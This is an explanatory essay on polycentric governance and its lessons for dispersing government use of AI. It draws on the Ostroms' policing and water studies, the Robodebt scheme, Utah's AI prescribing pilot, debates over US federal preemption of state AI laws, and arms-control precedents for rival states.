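A state can become more resilient without gaining adaptive capacity. Manual controls help with both, because they let a province keep its water running if its software fails and stop using software that no longer suits it. But a government that recovers well from its AI system's accidents may keep a poor system for longer, because no single accident is bad enough to force a change.

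## Polycentric governance as a counterweight

A government is more likely to drop a poor system if somebody nearby already runs a better one. Supporters of polycentric governance want every state to contain such alternatives, through many decision centres that are formally independent but take account of one another under shared rules.

The scientist and philosopher Michael Polanyi introduced the term "polycentric" in 1951, and Ostrom, Tiebout and Warren (1961) used it in an argument about American cities. A typical city region had dozens of overlapping towns, school districts and water boards. Reformers who saw this as "organized chaos" wanted to merge them into one metropolitan government, an ideal that Ostrom, Tiebout and Warren nicknamed "Gargantua". The three replied that the separate bodies could work as a system if they competed for residents, made contracts with one another and had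 somewhere to settle disputes.

They also distinguished providing a service from producing it. A town of 5,000 people can decide how much policing it wants and raise the money, then hire the county's police to do the work. The town gets the advantages of a large force without giving up the decision, and it can hire someone else if the work is bad.

Elinor Ostrom, Vincent's wife and colleague, extended the idea to shared resources such as fisheries, forests and irrigation canals. She found that users often write and enforce their own rules, and that they can monitor one another with little effort. On some Spanish canals, the farmer waiting for the next turn watches the farmer whose turn it is. In a 2010 article on climate change, she argued that cities, companies and governments could start cutting emissions without waiting for a global treaty, though she warned that some would leave the work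 to others.

Early polycentric theory covered only governments. Vincent Ostrom, in *Polycentricity*, used "political" as a synonym for "government". Later versions include companies and voluntary groups, but Carlisle (2018), in *Governing Complexity*, counts a body as a decision centre only if it has considerable freedom to make rules. By that test, a company that sells an AI model to a province supports the system but is not a decision centre. However, the company is in effect making rules if the model's settings determine who gets a licence.

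### Decentralization and fragmentation

In a polycentric state, local bodies hold authority in their own right, whereas in a decentralized state the centre lends them authority and can take it back. The difference can be hard to see, because a central government may give local bodies formal independence and then control the results through grants and reporting rules. For example, a province has little real choice if it may legally refuse the national AI system but would lose its hospital funding by doing so.

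In a fragmented state, the governing bodies are independent but ignore one another. The 1961 article gave the example of Pasadena, a Californian city that could not control its smog because many of the causes lay outside its boundaries. Pasadena needed some joint authority over the whole area that shared its air, however well it governed itself.

Claudia Pahl-Wostl and Christian Knieper used this distinction in a 2014 study of water governance. They treated the spread of power and the quality of coordination as separate dimensions, which gives four types of government, as Pahl-Wostl, Basurto and Villamayor-Tomas explain in *Comparative case study analysis*.

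| | Weak coordination | Strong coordination |
|---|---|---|
| Power concentrated | Ministries in the capital work against one another | One centre runs a consistent policy |
| Power spread out | Fragmented | Polycentric |

### When many centres should help a state adapt

In a model developed with Rebecca Gruby, Carlisle lists five conditions that should help a polycentric system adapt:

1. The centres use different rules and methods.
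2. Shared rules limit what each centre may do, reward experiments and let new bodies join.
3. The centres have regular ways to exchange information and learn from one another.
4. People can hold each centre to account.
5. The centres have several ways to settle disputes, some of them quick and cheap.

Variety is easily lost because nothing stops independent centres from all choosing the same policy, as when ten provinces each buy the same AI model. Exchanging information helps good ideas spread, but it also encourages every centre to copy an early success. March's simulation of learning in organisations suggests a compromise in which centres pool their results quickly but give up their own methods slowly.

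Disputes can also cause a centralization spiral. Each dispute that goes to the capital for a ruling tends to move some authority there, and local officials get less practice at settling disputes themselves.

Elinor Ostrom used fisheries to make the same point about risk as the earlier example of ten provinces and their flood defences. If any new fishing policy has a one in ten chance of failing, the chance that three independent authorities along a coast all fail is one in a thousand. An authority whose policy fails can therefore usually copy a neighbour's working policy.

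Carlisle and Gruby built their model from other researchers' theories, and Carlisle calls it an ideal type that no real system fully matches. He then applied it to fisheries on the Northern Reef of Palau, a Pacific island country, where a polycentric system had developed from community control. The system did not deliver all the expected benefits, partly because some of the model's conditions were missing.

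### Small police departments

The best-known evidence comes from American policing, where reformers in the 1960s and 1970s wanted to merge small forces to save money and improve service. In *Police Consolidation and Economies-of-Scale*, Elinor Ostrom (1976) questioned whether larger forces brought those savings.

In Indianapolis, she and her colleagues compared three small towns that had their own police with three similar, adjacent neighbourhoods patrolled by the city's force. They asked residents about crime, response times and their opinion of the police. The small forces did better on most measures. Whitaker, Ostrom and Parks (1977) later discussed this use of surveys in *Using Citizen Surveys to Evaluate the Organization of Policing*. Near Chicago, researchers compared two poor, mostly black villages with three similar neighbourhoods in the city. Chicago spent about 14 times as much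 on policing its neighbourhoods as the villages did on theirs, yet residents reported roughly the same quality of service.

Similar studies followed in St Louis, Grand Rapids and Nashville. None found a large central department that outperformed smaller ones in similar neighbourhoods across several measures. A wider study of 80 metropolitan areas found that police forces rarely duplicated each other's patrols. It also found that patrols were more efficient in areas with many separate forces, while areas with few radio centres and crime laboratories did better than those with more. The results favour separate patrols that share expensive equipment.

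These studies measured everyday service, so they do not show whether small forces were quicker to recognise a new kind of crime or to drop a method that had stopped working. Residents of small towns may also have chosen to live there partly because they liked how the towns were run.

Boettke, Lemke and Palagashvili (2016), in *Re-evaluating community policing in a polycentric system*, credit the Ostrom studies with undermining the belief that only consolidation could work. But they report that community policing, which tried to spread the benefits of small departments by bringing officers closer to residents, was generally ineffective once departments across the country had adopted it. A big-city department can introduce foot patrols and residents' meetings without giving any neighbourhood the power to replace its police. If the small towns did well because they had that power, those reforms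 left out what made the small towns successful.

### Rivers in 29 basins

The research on river basins comes closer to testing adaptive capacity. *From applying panaceas to mastering complexity* compared 29 basins in richer and poorer countries and found that basins with dispersed power and effective coordination performed better. Polycentric governance was also strongly related to the ability to respond to climate change.

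*A Comparative Analysis of Water Governance, Water Management, and Environmental Performance* (Knieper and Pahl-Wostl, 2016) examines which combinations of conditions led to good results in nearly the same set of basins. It scores each basin from 0 to 1 on every condition. A basin's score for a combination is its lowest score on any condition in it, so a basin that scores 0.8 for polycentric governance, 0.7 for income and 0.9 for honest government scores 0.7 for all three together. If the combination is enough to produce good water management, the basin should also score at least 0.7 for water management.

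Polycentric governance, together with high incomes and low corruption, was enough for good water management. The researchers judged management by how well officials monitored the water and responded to pollution, which is close to the "noticing" part of adaptive capacity. But river health depended mainly on how heavily people used the rivers, and some rivers in badly governed areas were in good condition because they were under little pressure.

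The measure of polycentric governance included technical capacity, so a competent government would score higher even if it was no less centralized. Rich countries with honest officials may also find it easier to let many bodies share power, so good government could explain both the polycentricity and the well-managed water.

The small number of cases is another limit. Ten yes-or-no conditions can combine in 1,024 ways, so 29 basins would leave at least 995 combinations without an example. Pahl-Wostl and colleagues acknowledge this problem and add that these methods were not designed to study change over time, which is a serious gap when the question is whether governments adapt.

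Other studies of water suggest that the right arrangement depends on the problem. *Successful water governance pathways across problem contexts* examined 41 cases of polluted rivers and overused groundwater and found three routes to success. All three required governments with enough capacity to act, but no single feature was enough by itself. Garrick and De Stefano (2016), in *Adaptive capacity in federal rivers*, reviewed research on rivers in federal countries and found that dividing authority encourages local innovation but makes it harder for governments along the same river to cooperate, as they must to adapt as a whole.

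### Hidden power, blurred responsibility and delay

One group may dominate a governance system that has many centres on paper. In *The black box of power in polycentric environmental governance*, Morrison, Adger and colleagues distinguish three kinds of power. Power by design is written into laws and budgets. Pragmatic power belongs to the people who apply the rules and can quietly ignore them. Framing power is the ability to shape what others regard as the problem.

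Their example of the Great Barrier Reef involves all three. The Australian and Queensland governments share responsibility for the reef, and its World Heritage status adds international pressure. This protection is formally strong, but officials sympathetic to industry used their discretion to avoid applying rules on new threats, while industry groups, politicians and parts of the media presented regulation as an obstacle to economic growth.

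AI suppliers could gain similar influence. If one company chooses the default settings for ten provinces, trains their officials and warns them that every alternative is unsafe, it may control all ten even though they look independent.

Having several levels of government can also protect against capture. Carlisle cites the argument that a special interest will find it harder to control several levels than one. Morrison and colleagues don't reject polycentric governance, but they want researchers to measure who gets their way, and they point out that a powerful central body can sometimes steer the others with good results. They suggest that highly decentralized arrangements may suit familiar problems with agreed solutions, while new and disputed problems may need a stronger centre. Government use of AI is new and disputed, so on this reasoning it may need more central direction.

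When several bodies share a duty, each can leave it to the others. In a 2011 study that Carlisle cites, Evan Lieberman found this in the control of infectious disease in South Africa's Eastern Cape. Citizens could not tell whom to blame, so officials had little to lose by doing nothing. Naming one body with final responsibility for each task would help, as would publishing results and using outside monitors. But naming one body removes some of the overlap that makes the system robust.

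Coordination also takes time and money, and rivalry between centres can prevent it. According to research that Carlisle describes, local authorities in China's Pearl River basin competed so intensely for resources that the whole system became worse at adapting.

Advocates may also choose cases that support their view. Almost every country has many public bodies, so a researcher can call any success polycentric and any failure badly coordinated. Thiel (2017), in *The Scope of Polycentric Governance Analysis and Resulting Challenges*, finds that scholars use the term variously to describe how governments are organised, to recommend a way of organising them and to explain results. A fair test would classify governments before assessing their performance and include polycentric systems that failed.

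### Dispersing AI inside a state

The police studies suggest sharing whatever is expensive and keeping decisions local. A national agency could run secure computers, fix software flaws and publish test results, while each province chose its own models and decided how to use them.

Using several suppliers reduces the risk of total failure. If each supplier has a 5 per cent chance of a serious fault in any year, splitting ten provinces between two suppliers with unrelated faults cuts the chance that all ten fail together from 5 per cent to 0.25 per cent. The provinces can also compare results. The second supplier is little help in an emergency unless a province can move its data and its staff know the other system, so a few offices should practise switching every year.

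Local officials also need authority to override the software, and someone should check whether their overrides improve decisions. Suppose a model makes 1,000 decisions about disability benefits and gets 100 of them wrong. In one office, staff correct 60 of the mistakes but change 30 correct decisions to wrong ones, leaving 70 errors. In another, they correct 30 mistakes but introduce 60, leaving 130 errors. The second office should probably override less often. Override records also serve as a warning system. If staff in one district suddenly reject 20% of the model's decisions instead of 5%, something there has probably changed.

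Independent audit is useful only if the auditor's findings can stop a bad policy. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which used simple automation rather than AI, estimated people's fortnightly earnings from their annual income and billed them for benefits it had supposedly overpaid. In 2017 a member of an independent tribunal ruled the method unlawful, but the tribunal could correct only the case before it. The government neither appealed nor stopped the scheme, and few people learned of the ruling because the tribunal did not publish such decisions. The government stopped using the method in late 2019 and later agreed to refund about A$721 million.

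Auditors may also be reluctant to offend the organisations that pay them. Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) tested a remedy with 473 factories in Gujarat, India, where each factory normally chose and paid its own pollution auditor. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories then polluted less. Governments could use the same arrangement for companies that audit AI, although a model's mistakes are harder to recheck than factory emissions.

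### Utah's prescribing pilot

Utah shows how one region can test a risky use of AI before others decide whether to copy it. In October 2026 the state began a pilot in which an AI system from the company Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026) reports that the system can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. A doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, a doctor reviews the decisions after the prescriptions are issued. After that, a doctor checks a weekly sample.

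These samples are large enough to reveal common mistakes but not rare ones. If the first 100 prescriptions contain no serious error, the true error rate could still be as high as 3 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. After 500 without an error, the upper limit falls to 0.6 per cent. If one prescription in 1,000 is dangerous, there is only a 39 per cent chance that the first 500 will include one. That may be good enough for acne creams but would not be for heart drugs, so another state should not treat success in Utah as proof that AI can prescribe everything.

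The pilot will help other states most if Utah publishes the failures as well as the successes, and if officials say in advance what results would make them restore closer supervision or stop. Otherwise the pilot might expand just because it is already running, and other states would learn little except that Utah still allows it.

### Who may override whom

American states can run such experiments only where federal law leaves them room. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove from a budget bill a measure meant to stop states from regulating AI for up to ten years. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states whose laws his administration considered too burdensome. Threatening to withhold funding is one way a central government can reduce local autonomy without abolishing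 it.

The dispute continued in October 2026, when Politico published an AI bill that the company Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that the bill would have overridden some state laws. Anthropic said this wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

Supporters of federal override have a reasonable case. A small company may struggle to follow fifty sets of rules, and a large state such as California can set the standard for people who have no vote there. A dangerous model can also harm people across state lines, just as smog from outside Pasadena drifted into the city. Opponents reply that Congress may pass a weak law, or none, while preventing the states from trying anything better.

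States can experiment with stricter rules, and Congress can observe the results, only if the federal rule is a minimum rather than a maximum. American law on car pollution is a compromise. California may ask for permission to set stricter limits than the federal government, and other states may copy California's rules but may not write a third set, so manufacturers face two standards instead of fifty. But in 2025 Congress and the president revoked several of California's permissions, and the state sued. Because California needs federal permission, its freedom is closer to decentralization than to polycentric governance.

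### Recent proposals for many regulators

Some proposals would divide AI regulation among private bodies. SB 813, a 2025 California bill, would have let the state approve several independent organisations to set safety standards and certify AI developers. Certified developers would have gained some protection from lawsuits. The bill did not pass that year. Several certifiers could try different tests, and a new one could enter if the others missed a danger. But developers might choose the most lenient certifier, as banks did with credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. The bill that Anthropic circulated in 2026 would not have required evaluators to be licensed. This would make entry easy, but would weaken the shared rules that distinguish a polycentric system from a fragmented one.

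In the European Union, the European Commission already supervises general-purpose AI models, while national authorities supervise most other uses of AI. This division broadly follows the principle that a regulator's territory should match the problem. For example, the Commission supervises a model used across the continent, and a national authority supervises a hospital's scheduling software. EU law also requires member countries to provide places where companies can test new systems under official guidance.

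In August 2025, the United Nations agreed to set up a scientific panel of 40 experts and a yearly dialogue between governments. Neither can give countries orders, so they mainly help governments learn from one another. China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization the same summer. Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Kemp (2020), whose *Goliath's Curse* warns against concentrated power, compared having one global regulator with having many. They thought a well-designed central body could be best, but that locking in a bad one could be worse than fragmentation.

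### Speed and defence

Most of the evidence for polycentric governance comes from local services and natural resources, such as policing in Indianapolis and the management of river basins. The people making decisions in these cases were not preparing for war with a rival that might exploit a slow decision. Rivalry might therefore make polycentric governance too risky, even if it works well in peacetime.

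How much polycentric governance slows decisions depends on how many bodies must agree. Suppose each of five authorities independently has an 80 per cent chance of reaching a decision within a week. If all five must agree, they act within the week only 33 per cent of the time, but if any one may act alone, at least one does so 99.97 per cent of the time. Poland-Lithuania gave every member of its parliament a veto and could barely act. Mission command lets officers act on their own, which can be faster than waiting for headquarters. A state could require several approvals before it attacked another country or connected AI to its nuclear weapons, while letting any province shut down a faulty system at once.

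Defence also needs money and forces that no province will supply on its own. Divided power was both a weakness and a strength for the Dutch Republic, a union of seven provinces. Its leading politicians distrusted the army and let it decay, and in 1672 French troops occupied much of the country within weeks. The Dutch stopped them by flooding a strip of land, though some farmers and towns resisted losing their fields. Meanwhile the navy, run by five separate admiralties, prevented an English landing. The provinces gave more power to a single military leader, William III, and the republic lasted until 1795.

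Ukraine is a modern example. From 2014 it merged more than 10,000 small local councils into fewer than 1,500 municipalities and gave them larger budgets. Maryna Rabinovych and colleagues (2023) link the country's resilience after Russia's 2022 invasion partly to these local governments, which sheltered displaced people and kept services running. But the war also led parliament, in late 2023, to move the income tax on soldiers' pay from local budgets to the national one so that the government could spend more on defence.

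Both countries combined central defence with local control of much else, which suggests that a state under threat does not have to centralize everything. In the earlier two-state game, a state loses almost nothing by falling behind in services such as acne prescriptions or disability benefits, so it can leave them to the provinces whatever its rivals do.

### Agreements between rivals

Falling behind in military command could be dangerous, so rivals may need to agree to hold back together. As in the repeated version of the two-state game, past arms agreements worked best when cheating was easy to see. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited battleships, which are hard to hide. It slowed competition in battleships for more than a decade, although navies put more effort into cruisers, whose numbers it did not limit, and Japan announced in 1934 that it would leave. Under a 1987 treaty, the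 United States and the Soviet Union eliminated nearly 2,700 missiles while each side's inspectors monitored the other's destruction of them. By contrast, the 1972 convention banning biological weapons provided for no routine inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly ran a large weapons programme after joining.

Limits on centralized AI would be hard to verify, much like the biological weapons ban. The rules that determine which rank approves a strike are contained in software and written orders, so a government could show inspectors one version and use another on the same computers.

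Rival states also lack several of the conditions Carlisle lists. They use different methods and can learn from each other to some extent, but they share few binding rules, and no court can reliably settle their disputes or hold them to account. Elinor Ostrom's farmers shared a canal, could see one another's fields and expected to remain neighbours, so cheating was easy to notice and harmed the cheater in the long run.

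Agreements are more promising where each side would want the limit even if the other cheated. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. They set up no way to verify compliance, but neither leader had much to gain from giving AI that decision.

Rivals could also reduce the pressure to act at machine speed. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on signals and rules to keep their warships from colliding, and their navies met every year to discuss incidents. A similar agreement for AI could include a direct line between commanders and a promise to explain any unexpected action by an autonomous vehicle. Governments would be reluctant to reveal secret failures, so they could start by explaining accidents that both sides can already see, such as a drone that crosses a border.
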